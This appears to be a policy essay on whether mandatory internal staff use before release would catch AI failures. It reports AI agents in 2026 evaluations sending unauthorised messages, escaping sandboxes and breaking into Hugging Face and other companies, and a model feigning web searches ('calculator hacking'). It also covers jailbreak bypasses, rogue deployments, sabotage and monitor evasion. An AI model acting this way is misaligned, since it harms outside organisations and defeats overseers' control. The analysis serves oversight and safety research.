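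Google had far more people trying Bard than any evaluation team could include, but it doesn't seem to have decided beforehand which complaints would stop the launch. OpenAI had standards, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model failed them. No law required this, and the tests could have led to the same decision even if no employee had used the model for real work.

### The pull of competition

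Developers say they are under pressure to hurry. In August 2026, Anthropic distinguished putting safety ahead of speed within one company from preventing a race to the bottom across the field, which it said requires coordination between government and industry. It called for a lawful and verifiable way to pace the industry as soon as possible. By the spring of that year, Anthropic had been producing training tasks faster than it could vet them.

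A company can resist the pressure for a while. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that year, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work. But this was one company's choice, and a rival that chose differently could have gained an advantage.

Bard is a good test of what requiring internal use would add. Google was in a hurry to answer ChatGPT, which had come out in November 2022. It still held a very large internal trial, then launched Bard despite the results. An eight-week minimum might have delayed the launch by a few weeks, but Google could then have released the same chatbot.

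A fixed minimum period might still have changed how managers received the warnings. If Google couldn't have launched before a certain date, fixing Bard before then would not have delayed the launch, and managers would have had less reason to resent a complaint in the second week. Exit criteria would have put more pressure on Google, because Bard's advice on landing a plane could have blocked the launch if someone had thought to write a criterion about dangerous answers.

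## Which failures does internal use miss?

Staff can use a model with a serious fault for weeks without encountering it. They may be too unlike the public to run into it, or they may be using a different version of the product. The fault may cause harm only when someone is trying to cause it, or it may be so rare that a few thousand people never see it. A longer period of internal use helps reveal rare failures, though less than one might expect, and does very little to reveal the others.

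### Employees are not the public

Suppose the 3,000 employees of Larch, an AI developer, are all adults who work mostly in English and use its system, Heron, for their jobs. Once Heron is public, it will get questions from fourteen-year-olds, from people who write in Yoruba or Tagalog, and from someone who can't sleep and is wondering whether to stop taking their medication. Some employees will have similar worries, but few would describe them to a system whose logs their employer can read.

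The best-documented case of this gap is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

The cause lay in training, where several reward signals score a model's responses. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

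OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, as did an A/B test that compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. OpenAI also has experienced model designers spend time talking with each new model, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose between a few people's unease and good test results, and it decided to launch the update.

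The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and other signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI later wrote that one of the biggest lessons was how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier.

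Some staff noticed this fault, but only as a problem of style, and the company released the model anyway, much as Google did with Bard. A reply that a model designer finds cloying might persuade someone in a crisis to do something reckless, and the designer is unlikely to discover that by chatting with the model at work.

The A/B test did include members of the public, but it failed because of what OpenAI measured. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, and the update had partly trained the model to get thumbs-ups. Another month of staff use would not have supplied the missing measurement. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking launches over bad behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before some launches. Those volunteers will be more varied than OpenAI's staff,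 but people in distress probably won't be among the first to sign up.

### The version that staff run

Internal use can miss faults even when software engineers are using a tool made for software engineers. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become worse, and at first the company could not reproduce the problem through its own use or its tests. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes.

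One change deliberately traded answer quality for speed. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before answering, because long reasoning sometimes made the program look frozen. Its internal tests had found the answers only slightly worse and much faster. But users preferred the better answers, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

Another failure was a bug that deleted Claude's record of its earlier reasoning. Claude normally keeps this record so that it can see why it made each edit. To save users money, Anthropic decided on 26 March to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program instead cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

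This bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and internal use. It was uncommon because it appeared only in sessions that had sat idle. A staff-only experiment on Anthropic's servers made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and it credits the users who sent feedback and examples.

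The third change was an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words and the text between steps to 25. Anthropic released it on 16 April alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, after several weeks of internal testing. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic has promised that a larger share of its staff will use the exact public build of Claude Code, rather than the version it uses to test new features. Internal use is valuable largely because staff get new features before customers do, but staff who have those features are not using the same product as customers. Splitting staff between the two versions leaves fewer people testing each.

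These faults wasted users' time and money but don't seem to have endangered anyone. A difference between versions could hide a dangerous fault in the same way. Two of the three changes affected only models already on sale, so a requirement to use each new model internally before release would not have covered those changes.

A company can have a good internal trial and still release an update that skips it. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm, did so on 19 July 2024. Its main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's computers to watch for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a new version of the sensor goes through automated and manual testing, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

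CrowdStrike also sent out small files listing new attack patterns for the sensor to detect. It classed these as configuration data rather than code, and checked them with an automated validator instead of a staff trial. The company had stress-tested the template for this type of file in March, and four earlier files built on it had worked. On 19 July a bug in the validator let through a file with bad data. Loading the file made the sensor try to read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had hit 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted airlines, banks, media companies and hospitals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*.

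A staff trial would almost certainly have caught this fault, since a few office computers running a recent sensor would have crashed within minutes. Cybersecurity Dive concluded that CrowdStrike needed both dogfooding and canary deployment, in which a small group gets an update first. CrowdStrike promised a staggered rollout that starts with a canary deployment. The outage is good evidence for requiring internal use to catch faults that appear immediately on any machine. It also shows the risk of allowing exemptions.

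The exemption did have a purpose, though, because attackers change their methods quickly and a description of a new attack is much less useful after weeks of internal trial. AI developers make similar small, urgent changes to filters and system prompts. If a rule had required staff to use every such change for eight weeks before release, OpenAI could not have altered GPT-4o's system prompt on that Sunday night, and users would have had the sycophantic version for longer.

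### Users who mean harm

Larch's engineers have no reason to trick Heron into planning a cyberattack, and one who tried might lose their job. Developers therefore employ red teams, people who attack a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses.

Even extensive red-teaming leaves gaps. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Claude Mythos 5, a configuration of the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected security partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in the weeks before launch trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of harmful help.

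Three days after the launch, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and responses, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Access resumed on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

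Anthropic considers the bypass minor because every other model it tried, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but anyone with access to the other models can repeat the comparison. If Anthropic is right, the pre-launch testers missed nothing serious. An outsider's discovery still led to all customers losing access to Fable 5 within days. More staff use probably would not have prevented this, because staff would have been asking the model to do their work rather than looking for a bypass.

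Ordinary use is better at revealing the opposite fault, a filter that blocks harmless requests. The new classifier does this more often during routine coding and debugging, so engineers would notice it quickly.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the other users a model can attract after release. Between December 2025 and August 2026, the company disrupted operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, sellers of commercial spyware and state propaganda institutions. One operation ran a network of fake dating apps to defraud people, and others built surveillance systems to identify and monitor dissidents. Almost all of the operations used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos. The more sophisticated groups kept testing the safeguards and looking for ways around them. A period of internal use without incidents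 provides no evidence about groups like these, which may not start work until the day of release.

### Three divided by the number of tries

Rarity is the only cause of missed failures that more internal use addresses, and the size of the effect can be calculated. If a failure has probability p on each try, the chance of no failures in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n tries without a failure, this formula gives an upper bound on p at any chosen confidence level.

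One answer is to find the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent tries without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero.

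Suppose a company larger than Larch has 5,000 staff who each have 40 conversations a day with a new model. In 30 days they have 6 million conversations, and nobody sees a particular type of failure. The upper bound on the rate of that failure is 3 in 6 million, or 1 in 2 million. If the public then has 2 billion conversations a day with the model, that rate would mean 1,000 failures every day, which the month of internal use can't rule out.

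The calculation also overstates how much internal use can rule out, because it treats every conversation as an independent test and assumes that staff notice every failure. Forty conversations that one engineer has about the same program are hardly independent. If staff notice only one failure in ten, the bound rises tenfold to 1 in 200,000, and the public could encounter 10,000 failures a day.

The main problem is assuming that employees' conversations are a fair sample of everyone's. Suppose a failure happens only when the user is in acute distress, and that such conversations make up 1% of public use but 0.01% of staff use. Only 600 of the 6 million staff conversations are then relevant. If none of those 600 fails, the upper bound on the failure rate in such conversations is 3/600, or 0.5%. The public has 20 million such conversations a day, so up to 100,000 of them could go wrong daily.

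Doubling the internal period doubles the number of relevant conversations and halves the bound:

| Days of staff use | Relevant conversations | 95% upper bound | Possible public failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 600 | 0.5% | 100,000 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 0.25% | 50,000 |
| 120 | 2,400 | 0.125% | 25,000 |
| 3,000 | 60,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |

For a failure like this one, who uses the model matters much more than how long they use it. The company would need more than eight years of staff use to get the figure down to 1,000 a day. Two thousand outsiders of the right kind, each having one conversation a day, would produce the same 60,000 conversations in a month. A release to 1% of the public would produce 200,000 in a day, but it would expose real people to the fault.

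### Predicting rare failures without waiting

A test that produces no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this information to predict failures too rare to appear in a test of that size.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability. One can measure it by asking the same thing many times or, with less computation, by checking the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful sentence. Most of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries where the elicitation probability is highest.

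The useful discovery is that the highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Then, for large n, the data roughly follow

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−a)

where C and a are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In practice, if Q is written as a power of ten, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the size of the exponent by the same proportion.

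Suppose Larch tries 1,000 queries that ask Heron for help making a poison. The riskiest one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest one in a thousand reaches 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches about −2.67 at 10,000 queries and −1.78 at 100,000. Larch should therefore expect one of 100,000 queries to get a harmful answer about once in every 60 attempts, although its own test probably produced none.

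Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own weights elsewhere. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they falsely reassure developers. The method underestimated the risk of the single riskiest query about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

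A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a forecast that accurate could still help a developer judge whether to expect one failure a day or a thousand. To use the method, someone must first name the behaviour to look for. The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so an unlucky sample can throw them off, and the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test. Above all, Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and that attackers don't adapt. A forecast based on employees' conversations would therefore predict what happens when far more employees use the model, rather than when the public does.

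OpenAI has tried to address that problem by testing unreleased models on conversations from the public. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations that ChatGPT users had had with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted known kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and an automated audit searched for new ones. The researchers used the resulting rates as forecasts and checked them after release by running the same grader on real traffic.

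In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Their simulation, which replayed conversations, had a median error of a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least that factor from one model to the next, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the replay was right 92% of the time and the usual test 54%.

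The replay did less well against a much simpler method, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage over that assumption. Many rates had barely changed since GPT-5.2, so assuming no change was already fairly accurate. Developers most need to know about the categories that did change substantially, and the replay's forecast was closer in eight of those 11.

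The largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking had first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a replay would have revealed it before that model's release. It was the only significant new misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the period, so the evidence that replays can reveal new misalignment before release comes from one fairly common behaviour.

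Much of the value of replaying public conversations comes from which users are sampled. In the example of the distressed users, who account for 1% of public conversations, the highest failure rate that staff use did not rule out was 0.5%. At that rate, the failure would occur in 1 in 20,000 public conversations. A replay of 100,000 public conversations would therefore contain about five cases, while all 6 million staff conversations would contain about three.

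However, the sample used by Williams and colleagues excludes employees, business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something very private to discuss, or something to hide, may be more common among those excluded. Old conversations also can't include requests that people will think of only once a more capable model exists. OpenAI doesn't expect the replay to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages, so red teams still have to look for rare catastrophes.

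Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts without OpenAI's data. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An independent tester could therefore partly check a developer's forecasts, at least for chatbots.

GPT-5.2 identified only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations, but it recognised nearly all conventional tests. This advantage of replayed conversations matters more now. Transformer reports that Apollo Research did not treat GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested.

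Agents are the hardest systems to replay because rerunning their commands might delete real files. Williams and colleagues instead used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. When a GPT-5.4 judge tried to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids.

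OpenAI has since used this kind of replay on GPT-6 Astra, across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra set off about half as many high-severity alerts as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and never tried to get around the Auto-Review safeguard, against 5% for Sol. Because the tasks were internal, the replay can miss the same failures as the staff who set them. Even if every task had given Astra a chance to evade Auto-Review, the rule of three would give a 95% upper bound of about 1 attempt per 18,000 tasks. At that rate, agents doing a million such tasks a day could still make more than 50 attempts daily.

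## What harm can a model do while only its developer uses it?

METR's January 2025 paper, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, argues that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it, even while its developer is the only user. A longer period of internal use could therefore prolong that danger as well as delay the release. At the time, developers' safety policies concentrated on testing models before public release. METR observes that this approach suits cars, toys and medical devices, because most of the danger from those products is to the customer.

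Someone may steal the model weights, or the research secrets needed to build a similar model. Employees may use the model to do harm, or a few of them may decide in secret how to use a very powerful system. The model may also pursue aims that nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to computers outside the company's control. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. METR compares developers to researchers who study dangerous pathogens, who must take strong security measures long before anyone uses their work.

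METR still wants developers to test models before release, since customers can misuse them too. It also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, secure the weights they have before developing stronger models, and protect whistleblowers. An internal-use requirement is in some tension with this advice, because developers would have to try out a new model inside the company, where it can reach the most valuable systems.

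### Means, motive and opportunity

Larch's customers will use Heron through a chat window or a paid interface. Larch's staff may let Heron work on the code that trains its successor, the tests that check the successor's safety, and the computers that store both models' weights. Some staff may use a helpful-only version, which refuses nothing. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* lists this kind of access among the reasons internal use has its own risks. Another reason is that outsiders see very little of internal use.

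The guide attributes the danger to AI systems and to insiders. An AI system may underperform on purpose to hide what it can do, or behave well only during tests. An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model, possibly for a foreign government or a criminal group. Either could help make a weapon, send the weights outside the company or sabotage the company's research. Sabotage may be the hardest to notice. If someone corrupts the data that Larch uses to train Heron's successor, the successor could have a hidden flaw and pass it on to the next model.

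The likelihood of such harm depends on means, motive and opportunity. To tamper with its successor's training, Heron would need the skill to change the code without an engineer noticing, a tendency to do such things, and enough access to act before a monitor stopped it. Larch can test for the skill, search its logs for signs of the tendency, and limit the access. An insider's means depend on how much more Heron can help than a public model, and the opportunity depends on who may use the unfiltered version. The guide recommends reporting on insider risks to regulators in confidence, because publishing the defences would help people get around them.

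Another eight weeks of internal use wouldn't change Heron's skills or tendencies unless Larch retrained it. It would mostly give Heron more opportunity to do harm, since staff tend to give a model more permissions after a good month with it. But Larch's staff will keep using Heron after its release, with much the same access, so most of that opportunity would exist without the requirement. The requirement would mainly add time in which nobody outside Larch can examine Heron.

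The guide excludes honest mistakes, such as an agent deleting a database because the task was too hard for it. These are probably the most common accidents when staff use a model for ordinary work.

An internal-use requirement would lengthen the time that staff use a model before release, but not the time spent training or testing it. The incidents of 2026 therefore count against the requirement only if they happened during staff use.

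### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious incident began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. The agents in many of these runs were supposed to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some found ways to leave each other messages, starting on 12 May, and one reached the internet two weeks later. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this behavior in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage the agents caused in early July did not know how extensive the behavior was. OpenAI repaired the damaged system and resumed its cybersecurity tests.

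These tests measure how well a model can break into software. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters it applies to customers' versions. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said these safeguards were "intentionally not enabled".

From 10 July, agents that were mostly copies of one research model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for its messaging platform. They also got into a few accounts on other services. Meanwhile, some agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of linked computers used for research. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and announced it on 16 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the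 agents, and two days later OpenAI said that its models were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to agents persisting with tasks they could not solve. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in messages during the break-in. Most of the agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader required. They wrongly believed that the grader also checked how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

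OpenAI found that agents had probed its systems and sent each other unauthorised messages more and more often during a training run that contributed to the research model. The break-in happened in testing, and nothing in OpenAI's account involves employees using the model for ordinary work. OpenAI never planned to release that model, so a rule requiring internal use before release would not have applied to it.

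Staff use was the better protected stage. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it considered the riskiest, and its monitors did not cover these tests. It later estimated that its newer monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had studied the incident closely by then. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

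To measure how much the missing safeguards mattered, OpenAI also repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions around the model. The model's tendency to break into infrastructure could then fall by a factor of more than 100. Much of the danger therefore probably came from the test's stripped-down conditions.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest of these dated from April, though Anthropic later found a fourth case from January. The first three cases found happened in exercises involving Irregular, a company that tests AI models. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, but because of a misunderstanding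 between the two companies, they had internet access.

In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 collected credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data, and it continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

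These models had their normal safety training and were not helpful-only versions, but Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it puts around its public models. It says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That view is easier to accept for the research model, which stopped, than for Opus 4.7.

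Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Irregular was again running the test and that the fictional target shared a name with a real company. Irregular said that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. According to Google, Gemini stopped once it found that the companies were real.

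*谷歌承认其AI模型在安全测试中侵入三家公司系统* (吴, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, reports that Google admitted its AI had broken into three companies' systems during safety testing. Google had known since late July but disclosed nothing until journalists asked. Its reason was that the intrusions had done no damage, so it had no need to publish them. Meta had confirmed a similar case in early August.

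| Models | When | Stage | Known consequences | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | May to July 2026 | Training, then testing | Intrusion into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own network | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April 2026 | Testing | Intrusions into three organisations | Anthropic |
| Gemini | May 2026 | Testing | Intrusions into three companies | Sabin |
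| A Meta model | Confirmed August 2026 | Testing | Intrusion into another company's systems | 吴 |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Before 20 July 2026 | Staff use | OpenAI paused staff access | OpenAI |

The last row is the clearest case of a problem in staff use. After OpenAI rebuilt the safeguards, it replayed some of the sessions in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model had no good reason to get into other employees' machines, but tried to and failed.

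Ordinary work has affected outsiders too, including the state agency and the university whose systems Claude models misused.

Most of the serious incidents happened in tests rather than staff use, which gives supporters of an internal-use requirement some reassurance. The record is good evidence that testing was badly contained in 2026, but weaker evidence that staff use was safe, because developers looked hardest at tests and Anthropic had not finished searching its staff's own use by October. Cybersecurity tests also tell a model to attack something, so a model that mistakes a real company for a fictional one can do damage quickly. In a session about contracts, the same mistake might lead only to a strange email.

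### The pauses in training

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

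OpenAI estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. If the monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work.

The second pause followed another escape, in which a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's November document on managing frontier risk. 日本時事新聞 reports that a job now stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

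Both pauses mainly affected training and testing, which an internal-use requirement would not change. They also delayed OpenAI's models by weeks, which OpenAI chose to accept. A legal minimum for staff use would have added to the delay without addressing what had gone wrong.

### What outsiders have been able to check

Almost everything above comes from the developers. The broadest attempt at an independent assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be made public, and then published its own assessment of all four. It assessed whole companies rather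 than individual models so that it could repeat the study periodically without waiting for a model release.

METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It used the same three conditions of means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small one, but lacked the means to make it hard for the company to shut down. It expected such deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

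The events at OpenAI come fairly close to that description. Agents exchanged messages and shared access without permission for two months, although one team had seen part of this. The activity was also easy enough to stop after the alert, since OpenAI began shutting down the test runs the same day.

METR acknowledges that the pilot had weak points. A company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its information. Companies could also remove confidential details, and METR reported a removal only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its working relationships, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor central. But the companies had no right to block the final report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements.

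Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low, but that a catastrophe is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use, at least for misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in particular situations. A requirement to use models internally before release would therefore extend the period in which, by Anthropic's analysis, more of this risk arises.

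METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. The reviewers gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker to them in examples the company had withheld from the public version than in the published evidence.

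The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. A finding that depends on a model's limited capability also doesn't stay valid for long. Larch's staff will be the first to use Heron's successor, and if it is much more capable, the same safeguards may not be enough.

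Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors have. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can still remove confidential information, as it did from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up its research.

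Even full access might not show assessors how risky a model is. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies don't make claims about risk in a standard form that an auditor could confirm or refute, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Internal use would give assessors more to examine if the developer let them in, whereas outsiders can examine a publicly released model without the developer's invitation.

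### Stolen weights

A thief who copies Heron's weights can run Heron without Larch's filters, retrain it to refuse nothing, and keep it for good. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sets out five levels of security. Each level describes the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for an easy target.
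3. Organised criminal groups, and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable states' hackers.
5. Those same states' highest-priority operations.

Developers have only partly disclosed how secure they are. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted it or the most sophisticated insiders. That aim is closest to level 3. Google DeepMind's framework, as of 2025, recommended that the whole industry adopt roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. It didn't show what level Google had achieved. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it was tightening access to its weights, but didn't give a level.

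A longer internal period does not necessarily give thieves more time, because the weights exist from the end of training, whether or not Larch releases Heron. METR notes that a company can end the risks of using a model by switching it off, but has to guard the weights for as long as it keeps them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* says that outsiders probably would not find an internal model easier to steal than a public one, and might find it harder. One likely reason is that an internal model runs on far fewer computers.

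Delay does make the weights more valuable to a thief. Once Heron is public, anyone who wants its help can buy a subscription, so the weights are valuable mainly to people who want to remove the filters or avoid being watched. Before release, the thief also gets access to a model that nobody else outside Larch can use. The theft of OpenAI's Astra, which has a Critical rating for hacking, would be much more dangerous before defenders had used it to repair their software.

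Suppose thieves have a 0.1% chance of stealing Heron's weights in any given week, before or after release, and the requirement keeps Heron internal for five extra weeks. The requirement doesn't change the chance that Heron is ever stolen, but there is about a 0.5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵) that it is stolen during those five weeks, while it is still better than anything on the market. The weekly figure is invented, and nobody outside the companies could give a reliable one. The chance would be higher if an unreleased model attracts more determined thieves, which *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* predicts will happen as the gap between internal and public models grows.

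Secrecy gives an unreleased model some protection, because a thief may not know it exists. A rule that made Larch announce the start of Heron's internal period would remove part of that protection. Larch could report the date to a regulator in confidence instead.

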